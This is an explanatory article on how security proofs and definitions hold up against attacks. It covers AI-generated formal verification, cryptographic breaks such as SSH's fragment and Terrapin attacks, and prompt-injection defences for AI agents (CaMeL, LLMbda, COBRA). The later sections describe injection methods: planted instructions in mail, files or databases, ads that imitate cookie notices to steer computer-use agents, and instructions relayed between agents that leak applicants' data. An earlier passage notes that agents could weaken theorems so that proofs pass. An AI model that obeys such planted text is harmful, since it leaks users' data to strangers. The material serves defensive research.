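A proof can be valid even though its theorem is useless. Suppose the email company proves that its agent sends mail only to approved addresses, but a mistake in the definition makes every address count as approved. Lean would accept the proof. The company could discover the mistake by reintroducing an old bug that let the agent email strangers. If the theorem can still be proved, it doesn't rule out the behavior it was meant to prevent.

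DeepMind's team made this kind of check with two Signal bugs that developers had fixed long before. EconoTimes reports that, for each bug, a machine-checked proof showed that the buggy program violates a symbolic security theorem. This is better evidence than a failed search for a proof, because an agent can also fail when a theorem is true but hard to prove.

The check shows that the theorems are strong enough to exclude two real faults. But two is a small number, and both faults were known before the project. Both also concerned the symbolic theorems, so the check provides less evidence about the computational ones. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it examined.

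The researchers verified a small command-line program linked to Signal's code library, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, side channels and key generation among the things outside the proof. Side channels include the timing attacks that Kocher published in 1995. Key generation matters because a phone could have a faulty generator that outputs only zeros. The proofs would still be valid, but an attacker could guess the keys and read the messages.

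*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about liblzma, a widely used compression library. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified code, except for one central function that had to be rewritten because the verification tools could not handle its structure. The project aimed to rule out memory errors, but a well-known attack involving the library had used its build and release process, so no proof of memory safety would have stopped it.

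### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's verification project covered far more software than DeepMind's but proved a simpler property. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

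Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, took the property to be proved from existing tests. Developers often test a library by fuzzing, which means feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Each test enters the library through a small program called an entry point. Claude proved that 239 entry points exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code).

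The theorems cover every input under 64 MB. An input of that size has about 500 million bits, so there are roughly 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. During this work, Anthropic found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

Using existing tests meant the team didn't have to work out what each library is supposed to do, but the guarantee covers only the chosen entry points and may leave out code that those tests never reach. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee also applies to a model of the Linux operating system on RISC-V processors. Most phones and personal computers use other processors, so they run different compiled code.

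A library that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. For example, a library that unpacks a file into the wrong contents and then exits normally satisfies the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, deals with logic bugs like this one, which break the implicit rules of how a program should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can rule out such bugs.

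An email agent could meet the same no-crash specification while forwarding every message to a stranger.

### Why cheap proofs move the risk into the specification

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper. He pointed out that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The projects of 2026 support his prediction about cost. But the checker has no information about what people wanted, so it will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

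Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. They have an interest in this conclusion because they work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such expertise, but the Signal project supports it. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's post, asked who was going to read six million lines of Lean. Nobody has to, because the kernel checks the proofs, but people do have to read and understand the 26,000 trusted lines. These would fill two or three paperbacks, by his estimate of about 10,000 lines per paperback. Each trusted line supports about 250 lines of proof, and a mistake in one could make a large part of the proof irrelevant.

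DeepMind had human experts review every specification. Its agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. This saves a lot of time, but the reviewers depend on the agents to mark the parts that need another look.

When proofs take little human effort, people may also lose a chance to notice mistakes. Turning an informal argument into something a computer can check often exposes gaps in the definitions. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an AI agent's long-term memory from tampering, lists corrections to its specification that were found this way. A person who struggles with a proof for months has time to ask whether the theorem makes sense, but an agent that finishes overnight may not ask unless told to.

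Agents that can edit the specification could make a hard proof easy by weakening the theorem. In the liblzma project, agents could propose changes to a specification, but a person had to approve each one before the agents used it.

Sometimes people can compare a theorem with an independent statement of it. When Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what that theorem says. A company verifying an email agent has nothing comparable to check its theorem against, because there is no agreed statement of what the agent must not leak.

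Faults can also lie in the trusted base, meaning the definitions, tools and code that a proof takes for granted. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), which uses Lean to prove limits on what AI agents can do, states that its readers have to trust Lean's kernel, the definitions, and the stated assumptions about the system in use. For example, Lean doesn't check whether the software meant to intercept an agent's actions catches all of them.

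Ordinary tests can catch some of these faults. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote under four kinds of check. Proofs are the strongest, and the others compare outputs with known correct answers, exchange messages with independently written programs, and measure whether the running time reveals secrets. If a specification described a cipher incorrectly, code could satisfy it and still fail the test against known answers. The timing test can detect vulnerability to Kocher's attack, which a proof about outputs alone would miss.

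A clear statement of scope helps users decide which of these tests they still need. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* discusses Nadim Kobeissi's criticism of several verified cryptographic libraries over concerns that included reused nonces and missing validation checks. Kobeissi compared them with verified libraries from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which have the same kinds of potential gap. However, AWS says openly that it has verified only parts of its code, keeps machine-readable records of which parts, and rechecks the proofs whenever the code changes.

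## Deciding what a successful attack has refuted

Suppose someone shows that the email agent has leaked a payslip. The company has a reason to change something, but it may not be obvious what. A security guarantee rests on a definition, an assumption, a proof, often an idealised component, and a match between the analysed system and the one in use. An attack can refute any one of these and leave the rest intact, and each fault needs a different repair.

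### Attacks that left the definition alone

SIKE was a candidate for encryption that would resist quantum computers. Its private keys were secret maps between elliptic curves, and each user published the curve their map led to and the map's values at a few chosen points. The security proof assumed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the map from this information. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for such schemes, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a way to do it. Their program recovered a key at the lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack refuted the assumption, but the proof's reduction was still correct and the definition of chosen-ciphertext security didn't need to change. Larger keys didn't solve the problem, since the attack broke even the highest security level within a day, so the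 designers had to abandon the mathematical problem SIKE was based on.

The fault in OCB2 was in its security proof. Rogaway published this authenticated encryption scheme in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. It uses a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, and the proof missed that OCB2 does not always meet them. Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu noticed this in 2018 and showed how to forge a message after obtaining a single encryption. Other researchers soon extended the attack to reading messages. The attack works no matter how strong the underlying cipher is, so no assumption had failed, and forgery already counted as a break under the definition. A small change to the way OCB2 handles the last block of a message makes the theorem true. This is the only one of the five faults described here that a proof checker such as Lean is built to catch.

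Many proofs, including those for the Fiat-Shamir method, treat a hash function, which scrambles data into a short string, as if its outputs were truly random. In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a claim about a computation by sending the prover random challenges. Fiat-Shamir removes the interaction by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of the messages so far. Researchers had known since the early 2000s that this can fail with real hash functions, but the known failures were in protocols designed to fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a standard protocol. They wrote a program that runs the hash function itself, which let them prepare for the challenges and produce a proof of a false output that the verifier accepts. A truly random function has no code for a program to run, so the security proof in the ideal setting still holds. Replacing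 the hash function does not help, because attackers can adapt the program to any replacement. Designers have to restrict the programs, for example by choosing a hash that is too complex for them to compute.

The fourth case is the KRACK attack on WPA2, the Wi-Fi security standard. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a session key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that both parties are genuine. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker who blocks the fourth message can make the access point resend the third. The device then installs the same key again and resets its nonce counter, so it encrypts new data with keystream it has already used. The attacker never learns the key, and both proved properties still hold. The analysis had not covered when a device installs its key. Vendors fixed the flaw by making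 devices install each key only once.

### SSH and the proofs of 2002

SSH (Secure Shell) is the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers. It divides data into packets. Each packet begins with a field giving its length and ends with a tag, which the receiver checks to detect tampering. SSH also encrypts the length field to hide where packets begin and end. Both sides count packets, and the sender includes the count when computing the tag, so the receiver notices a missing or reordered packet.

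SSH originally relied mostly on CBC mode, which splits a message into blocks and XORs each one with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. For the first block of a packet, SSH used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet, so an eavesdropper had already seen that block before the sender used it. In February 2002 Wei Dai pointed out that an eavesdropper who could also choose messages could use this to tell which of two messages SSH had encrypted.

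Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, concluded that SSH's existing mechanism was insecure and proposed several small changes. One variant gave each packet a fresh random starting block. Another replaced CBC with counter mode, which generates a pad from a running count. They proved their variants secure in a chosen-ciphertext game, which they had to extend because decryption in SSH depends on how many packets have already arrived.

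Based on this work, the IETF's *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006) added counter mode as a standard option. But the main SSH standard still required implementations to support CBC, and OpenSSH, the dominant implementation, used it by default.

### Reading messages with fragments

In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered parts of messages by sending a server one block at a time. The server has to decrypt a packet's first block to get its length, and it can check the packet's tag only after the whole packet has arrived. The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier in the connection and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it, reads the first 32 bits as a length, and waits for that much data. The attacker then sends random blocks until the server reports a bad tag. The amount of data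 sent reveals the length, which gives the attacker part of the original message.

Suppose blocks are four bits long, the target ciphertext block followed 0110 in its original packet, and the cipher decrypts it to 1011. The original message block was 0110 + 1011 = 1101. The attacker resends the target block right after ciphertext block 1000, so the server computes 1000 + 1011 = 0011 and waits for three more units of data. The attacker counts the three units, adds 0110 and 1000, which anyone on the network can see, and recovers the message block, 0011 + 0110 + 1000 = 1101.

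This would always work against a server that accepted any length, although it would take about 134 million blocks on average. OpenSSH rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes and lengths that did not fit a whole number of blocks. A random length passes the first check with probability 2^−14, or about 1 in 16,000. If it passes, the attacker learns that its first 14 bits are zero and can recover 14 bits of the message. Recovering all 32 bits requires passing both checks, which has probability 2^−18, or about 1 in 262,000. Every attempt ends the connection, so the attacker needs a program that keeps reconnecting and sending the same secret. Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times from an unmodified server, but recovered all 32 only after altering the server to make the first check easier to pass.

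The 2002 theorems remained correct, but they concerned a game with no length field or fragments, in which the adversary submits complete packets and receives either a message or a single kind of error. That is why one variant, CBC with random starting blocks, could be proved secure even though it was at least as vulnerable as the SSH it was meant to replace. An attacker could tell with certainty, in a single connection, which of two chosen messages had been encrypted. The second block of one message starts with the number 0, and the second block of the other starts with 32. The attacker sends the first two ciphertext blocks back, and the server uses the first as a starting block and reads a length from the second. The server disconnects if the length is 0, which is too short, and waits if it is 32.

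Counter mode resisted the attack, as did two other variants from 2002. Albrecht and colleagues pointed out that this did not prove them secure, because the only available proofs used the definition that had just failed.

### Two new definitions and a correction

Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, supplied the missing proof for counter mode. In their game the adversary can deliver ciphertext in pieces of any size. The receiver stores the pieces in a buffer, decrypts the length field as soon as it can, and returns different errors for a bad length, a bad tag and bad padding. The theorem bounds the adversary's advantage by

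2 × (advantage in forging tags) + 2 × (advantage against the cipher) + 4 × (advantage in telling tags from random strings),

for up to 2^32 encrypted packets. Counter mode itself did not change, so this stage redefined security without altering the scheme. The drawback, which Paterson and Watson acknowledged, was that the results applied only to OpenSSH, because the length checks in the game were OpenSSH's own.

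*Security of Symmetric Encryption in the Presence of Ciphertext Fragmentation* (Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues, 2012) later gave a more general treatment, covering any scheme whose ciphertexts may arrive in pieces. It was also the first to formalise two goals of SSH's designers: hiding the boundaries between packets and resisting attackers who make a receiver wait indefinitely for data.

In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that the new definition of privacy permitted trivial attacks against every scheme, so no scheme could have met it. This fault is the opposite of the one in the 2002 definition, and no attack on a real system could have exposed it. Albrecht and colleagues repaired the definition, added one for integrity, and proved that three newer SSH modes met both: AES-GCM; ChaCha20-Poly1305, which OpenSSH had made its default in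 2015; and encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the tag from the ciphertext instead of the message. None of the three met the two extra goals from 2012.

### Terrapin

The next attack, described in *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023), deleted packets without needing to read them. It exploited how SSH starts counting packets before encryption begins, during the handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. An attacker on the network adds a packet to the handshake, of a type that receivers must ignore. The client's count is now one higher than the server's. The attacker then deletes the server's first encrypted packet, and the counts match again. This could turn off OpenSSH's new protection against inferring keystrokes from their timing. In a scan of about 15 million servers, 71.6% supported at least one vulnerable mode.

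The 2016 proofs covered two of the modes that the attack broke. Like the 2002 analysis, they assumed that both counters are at zero when encryption begins. The 2016 paper left out the pseudocode that contained this assumption, so Bäumer and colleagues had to look for it in *Cryptographic Security of SSH Encryption Schemes*, the 2020 doctoral thesis of Hansen, who co-wrote the paper. There had also been a warning in 2015, when Cédric Fournet described a similar attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, a related protocol. The TLS designers then went back to resetting the counters.

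Terrapin resembles KRACK more than it resembles the attack of 2009. It violates the goal that the receiver gets exactly the stream of messages that was sent, and that goal was the right one. Researchers had analysed the handshake and the encrypted channel separately, and the fault lay where the two meet. SSH failed to reset a counter to zero when it should have, whereas KRACK exploited a wrongly reset counter in WPA2.

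OpenSSH changed the protocol to fit the proofs by adding a "strict kex" extension, which resets the counters when encryption begins and ends the connection if an unexpected packet arrives during the handshake. The extension protects a connection only if both sides support it. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors the researchers had notified had released patches.

The same three researchers later changed the definition as well. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) defines a game in which the adversary may set the packet counters before the first encrypted packet, and breaks a mode if the receiver then accepts a new or out-of-order message. They analysed eight modes against adversaries who see only ciphertexts, who also know the messages, or who choose the messages. The table compares their results with the earlier ones on fragments, leaving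 out modes that use the old RC4 cipher.

| Mode | Packets delivered in fragments | Counters set by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CBC, tag computed from the message | Broken in 2009 | Secure unless the attacker chooses messages |
| Counter mode, tag computed from the message | Proved secure in 2010 | Secure unless the attacker knows messages |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | Proved secure in 2016 | Broken |
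| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Proved secure in 2016 | Broken |
| AES-GCM | Proved secure in 2016 | Secure in all three cases |

AES-GCM resists the attack because SSH gives it a separate counter that the attacker can't alter. The oldest mode, CBC, does well in the last column only because this game tests integrity and not privacy. Schwenk and colleagues deliberately left privacy out because the 2009 attack would have forced them to label CBC insecure. "Broken" also covers attacks of very different severity. Terrapin always works against ChaCha20-Poly1305 if the attacker knows the packet's length, but against encrypt-then-MAC it garbles the next packet, which often ends the connection. The new attack on CBC, in which the adversary chooses messages, succeeds with probability 2^−72, which is too low to be useful in practice.

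### Questions for a reported break

These cases suggest an order in which a reviewer could examine a new attack.

1. Did the broken system ever meet the definition? PKCS #1, which Bleichenbacher attacked, did not. The running code may also differ from the system that people analysed. Until 2016, OpenSSH's encrypt-then-MAC mode decrypted each packet before verifying its tag, which defeats the purpose of that design.
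2. Could the attacker have won the security game with the same moves? If so, the definition already forbids the attack, and the fault is in the proof, the assumption or an idealised component.
3. Would the attack work even if every component were perfect? If it would, as with OCB2, the proof is wrong. If not, the attacker has either solved the supposedly hard problem, as with SIKE, or used the inner workings of something that the proof idealised, as with Fiat-Shamir.
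4. If the attack falls outside the game, can designers change the system so that attackers have to stay inside it? Wi-Fi devices could install each key once, and SSH could reset its counters. But an SSH server in CBC mode could not wait for a complete packet before reacting, because it had to decrypt the first block to find out how much to wait for. The definition then has to change.
5. Does the attack also break other schemes that meet the definition? The 2009 attack broke a variant with a security proof, which is the best evidence that the definition was too weak.

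The fourth question leaves room for judgement, since Terrapin led to both kinds of repair.

The email agent's specification limits an attacker to 300 emails and requires a success probability below 1%. If someone finds a better way to write the emails and succeeds half the time within that limit, the attack is within the threat model. The company's estimate was wrong, much as SIKE's assumption was, but the definition can stay. If the attacker first practised on a rented copy of the same model, the attack is outside the threat model. The company can't prevent this if anyone can rent the model, so it has to change the threat model. If the data escaped through a remote image in a summary, the analysis left out something the mail program does. Blocking remote images would make the system match the analysis.

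### What a wrong diagnosis cost OpenSSH

In November 2008 OpenSSH published an advisory about the fragment attack. A British government agency had announced the attack but would not share the details, so the developers had to guess at them. They judged it "substantially similar" to the weakness known since 2002. But the earlier attack could only distinguish between two messages the attacker had chosen, whereas the new one recovered text the attacker had not chosen. The standard's countermeasure for the old attack, sending dummy packets, does not stop the new one.

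The advisory estimated that an attacker would need about 11,356 connections for an even chance of recovering 14 bits. It recommended counter mode and limits on reconnecting, but the developers did not think an emergency release was necessary. Their estimate of the immediate danger was reasonable for people logging in by hand, who would notice thousands of dropped connections.

The first patch made the two failed length checks produce the same error, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit attack. The attack on CBC with random starting blocks works even when every error looks the same, because the attacker only has to see whether the server is still waiting. Distinguishable errors were therefore not the whole problem, though someone might have thought so, especially since the 2002 game allowed only one kind of error. Two other plausible patches, removing the length checks and moving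 them after the tag check, would have raised the attack's success probability to 1.

OpenSSH 5.2 went further. It preferred counter mode, and after any error in CBC mode it waited until 2^18 bytes had arrived, computed a tag over them and then disconnected. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found in 2016 that an attacker could measure time instead of counting bytes, because the server computed one tag if the length was invalid and two if it was valid. In a test on a single machine, the whole process took about 880 microseconds with one tag and 1,500 with two. An attacker could learn 18 bits with probability 2^−19.

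Version 7.3 reduced this difference in August 2016. Hansen describes two more attacks, which he and his colleagues reported that December. One exploited a bug that had been present since version 5.2 and that OpenSSH fixed in March 2017. The other had been possible only since version 7.3. All three attacks therefore became possible in releases that patched an earlier attack.

Dropbear, a smaller implementation popular on routers, never patched CBC mode. Instead, it made counter mode the default in November 2008, so none of these later attacks on OpenSSH's patches affected it. But many old installations remained in use. In a scan seven years later, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found 886,449 Dropbear servers that still preferred CBC and were open to a variant of the original attack, along with 130,980 OpenSSH servers that had never received even the first effective patch.

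## Revising a property after attacks: prompt injection against AI agents

The short history of revisions for AI agents concerns control-flow integrity, the property that text from strangers cannot add actions to an agent's plan. In March 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design meant to give agents this property. By October 2026, researchers had found harms that the property does not rule out, leaks in CaMeL's software, and multi-agent systems that violate the property even though each agent satisfies it.

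### How CaMeL keeps strangers' text out of the plan

Most agents use one model to read both the user's request and text written by strangers, so either can influence the next action. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed having one model plan and another read the strangers' text. CaMeL develops this idea.

Suppose the email agent's user writes, "Find Anna's new address in my mail and send her the agenda." The planning model sees this request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has a second model extract the address, and sends the agenda there. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The second model is quarantined, meaning that it reads the messages but has no tools. The interpreter stores the extracted address in a variable whose value the planning model never sees. If a stranger's message contains an instruction to delete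 all the mail, the agent doesn't delete it, because the program has no step that deletes mail.

The stranger could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, and so receive the agenda. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy (a short Python function) checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could stop the agent from sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's message.

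The guarantee has several stated limits. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's threat model treats the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL doesn't stop side channels, such as a loop that runs a secret number of times and leaves that many entries in a server's log. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) says CaMeL's designers put one successful attack outside their threat model, in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a document says and the attacker has altered the document.

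In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design despite these limits, after what he called two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues later defined the property precisely in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent satisfies control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. It is CaMeL-secure under a given data policy if it also enforces that policy on every tool call.

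Testers can detect violations of control-flow integrity by comparing the agent's tool calls with the plan, without judging whether any email was harmful. But a plan may contain branches, and the definition allows strangers' data to determine which branch runs.

### Harm from a path already in the plan

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., January 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every cookie notice, login page and failed click it can foresee. Plans for computer use average 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

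At each branch, the interpreter chooses a path based on the quarantined model's report of what is on the screen. An attacker who controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, can manipulate that report and so influence the choice, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent's routine for dismissing such notices took it to the attacker's website. The attack did not violate control-flow integrity, because every action was already in the plan.

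The email agent has the same weakness if its user says, "Forward invoices to accounts and archive everything else." A fraudster then only needs to write a message that the quarantined model misclassifies as a genuine invoice.

CaMeL's data policies were supposed to handle such attacks, but Foerster and colleagues ran their agent without any. Policies work for a tool such as "send email", which always does the same thing, but a click at given coordinates might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer, so it gives a policy no definite action to check. The researchers instead tried two statistical checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and checking for agreement with a second model. Attacks got past both, and broadening the checks made them flag too many legitimate pages.

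Garby and colleagues found a more extreme case when they reran CaMeL without its policies. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who controls the file can then make the agent do almost anything, and the agent still satisfies control-flow integrity because the plan allows almost every action. The property therefore gives less protection when the plan allows more actions, but its definition doesn't measure how much the plan allows.

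Agents also complete fewer tasks when they plan without seeing the screen. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent, the isolated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Foerster and colleagues report an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, from 24.4% of tasks to 29.0%, but the higher figure allows three attempts. The first-attempt rate, calculated from their counts, is about 22%.

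### Noninterference and two leaks

Garby and colleagues proposed a stronger property in February 2026. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proved that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference.

Noninterference, an idea from 1982, compares two runs of the same program whose inputs differ only in something an observer isn't allowed to see, such as a bank balance. The program satisfies it if the observer can't tell the runs apart. The same definition can be used to protect decisions from strangers. If only the strangers' emails differ between the runs, nothing labeled trusted may differ. A summary of the emails can differ because it is labeled untrusted.

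Language models pick their words at random, so the definition has to compare probabilities. A run may also never finish, for instance because a label check stops it. Garby and colleagues therefore require the probabilities in the two cases to be compatible, which is weaker than being equal. If μ(x) and ν(x) are the probabilities that the observer sees result x, they are compatible when some function ω satisfies

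μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, and Σ ω(x) ≤ 1.

Suppose an agent prints "done" with probability 0.6 if the balance is low and 0.9 if it is high, and otherwise never finishes. These probabilities are compatible, because ω can give "done" the value 0.9. Now suppose the agent instead prints "poor" with probability 0.6 if the balance is low and "rich" with probability 0.6 if it is high. The values of ω would have to add up to at least 1.2, so this agent fails. If both runs always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal.

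The weaker requirement lets an observer learn a little from whether a run finishes. That is tolerable for a single run, but repeated runs cause one of the two leaks that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. CaMeL retries failed plans in an ordinary Python loop outside its interpreter, and this loop doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

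The other leak occurs when a line of code doesn't run. A program might set a flag and then clear it if a secret meets some condition. CaMeL's interpreter marks the flag as secret when the clearing line runs. If the program skips that line, the flag stays public, even though anyone who reads it can tell that the condition was false. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

Neither leak adds an action to the plan, so control-flow integrity held here too. The fault was in the label tracking that CaMeL's data policies rely on. CaMeL's designers had published no proof that the tracking was sound, and they called formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. The LLMbda proof, which Lean has checked, covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model.

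### Accepting some untrusted data

An agent that strictly obeys noninterference can't do some ordinary jobs, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. LLMbda therefore has an explicit instruction, called endorsement, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Endorsement is fairly safe when the value can take only a few forms. For example, a stranger who can only influence which of eight subject lines the agent uses controls at most three bits. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data can't cause secrets to leak.

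The July revision of their paper compares an LLMbda agent called Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They ran each task three times without an attack and three times with each of nine attacks. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 67% without its policies and 38% with them. The 75% and 67% figures are statistically indistinguishable, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, but halving the number of completed tasks makes an agent much less useful.

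Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, a document told the agent whom to pay, a case that CaMeL's designers had excluded. Randori's planning model had endorsed the document's contents. Forbidding endorsement blocked the attack, but it reduced the share of tasks completed from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

Control-flow integrity alone should stop many of these attacks, because in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs the attacker needs a tool call that the task's plan would not normally include.

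### COBRA's constraints on each branch

In October 2026, nine months after the paper on branch steering, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) added a second property, data-flow integrity. It requires the outcome to stay within what the user authorised, even when untrusted data determine the branch or the values that the agent passes to a tool. The new property covers the harm that control-flow integrity missed, but it is harder to check because a tester has to know what the user authorised.

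Their system, COBRA, enforces an approximation. The planning model writes a branching plan as before. Then, still without seeing any untrusted content, it lists which websites and tools each branch may use and what values it may send. COBRA resolves ambiguous clicks by checking the web request that a click causes. If a click would approve a loan, for instance, the request contains the loan's number, which a checking program can compare with the plan. If the user's request omits a necessary value and the plan has no trusted source for it, COBRA asks the user.

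To test it, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. They could also run 74 of these cases on other agents. Of these 74 attacks, 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the CaMeL version from January, so control-flow integrity gave almost no protection against branch steering. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. In 138 runs without an attack, COBRA wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4.

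The benchmark has nine groups of attacks, each aimed at one of COBRA's protections. When the researchers disabled the protection that a group targets, 55% to 100% of the attacks in that group succeeded, for a total of 174 out of 199 (87.4%). Removing the separation between planning and reading let through 6 of the 9 attacks aimed at it, so COBRA still needs control-flow integrity.

This shows that each protection stops the attacks it was designed for. It is weaker evidence about attackers who look for gaps between the protections, because the same team chose both the attacks and the protections. COBRA's checks are ordinary code, which is harder to manipulate through wording than a trained filter, but a language model writes the constraints they enforce. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct constraints for 30 cases by hand and compared them with the model's. The model got 28 right. One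 of its errors blocked a legitimate action and the other permitted an unauthorised one.

COBRA also depends on descriptions of what a website's requests mean. On an older benchmark, WASP, it had to work at first without these descriptions, so it could only restrict which sites the agent contacted. Fourteen of 19 attacks succeeded by misusing a permitted site, and none did once COBRA had the descriptions. Even with them, COBRA cannot stop some attacks, including those that change only the wording of a permitted comment and those in which a dishonest server does something harmful in response to a normal request.

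### Secure agents that fail together

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Also in October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether such a system satisfies control-flow integrity if each of its agents does.

They built one with three CaMeL agents. A coordinator asks a database agent for information about job applicants, uses its quarantined model to summarise the answer, and asks a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents' planning models never receive it, but the coordinator's program pastes the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as its user's instruction. That agent's planning model receives the planted text and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to a stranger.

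Each agent stayed within a plan based on what it took to be its user's instruction. The assumption that this instruction is trustworthy is reasonable when the user is a person, but wrong when the user is another agent passing on text from strangers. Universally composable definitions in cryptography avoid this mistake by letting the surrounding system choose even the honest parties' inputs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that a hierarchy of two or more agents violates control-flow integrity if any agent has a tool with untrusted output. They assume that an agent's user can ask it to call any tool and use the result in a later call, including a call to another agent. If the agent with the tool has a subordinate, some request makes it call the tool and write the subordinate's instruction from the output. If it is a subordinate, its superior can ask it for the tool's output and send that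 output back as a new instruction. In both cases an agent's plan depends on untrusted data, which control-flow integrity forbids.

They then measured how often attacks succeed on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents. The rates below are averages over five models, with 949 attacks on each.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
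| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL, which also protects messages between agents | 0.0% |

The 0.2% success rate is consistent with the theorem, which proves that for every such system some request lets untrusted data into a plan, but not how often users make such requests or how often an attacker benefits. For an attack to succeed on the benchmark, the task must pass untrusted text from one agent to another, the planted instruction must survive any summarising, the receiving model must follow it, and that agent must have the tool the attacker needs. The benchmark's fixed attacks rarely met all these conditions, and only about nine of 4,745 succeeded. All of these were against GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and used the weakness that the theorem describes.

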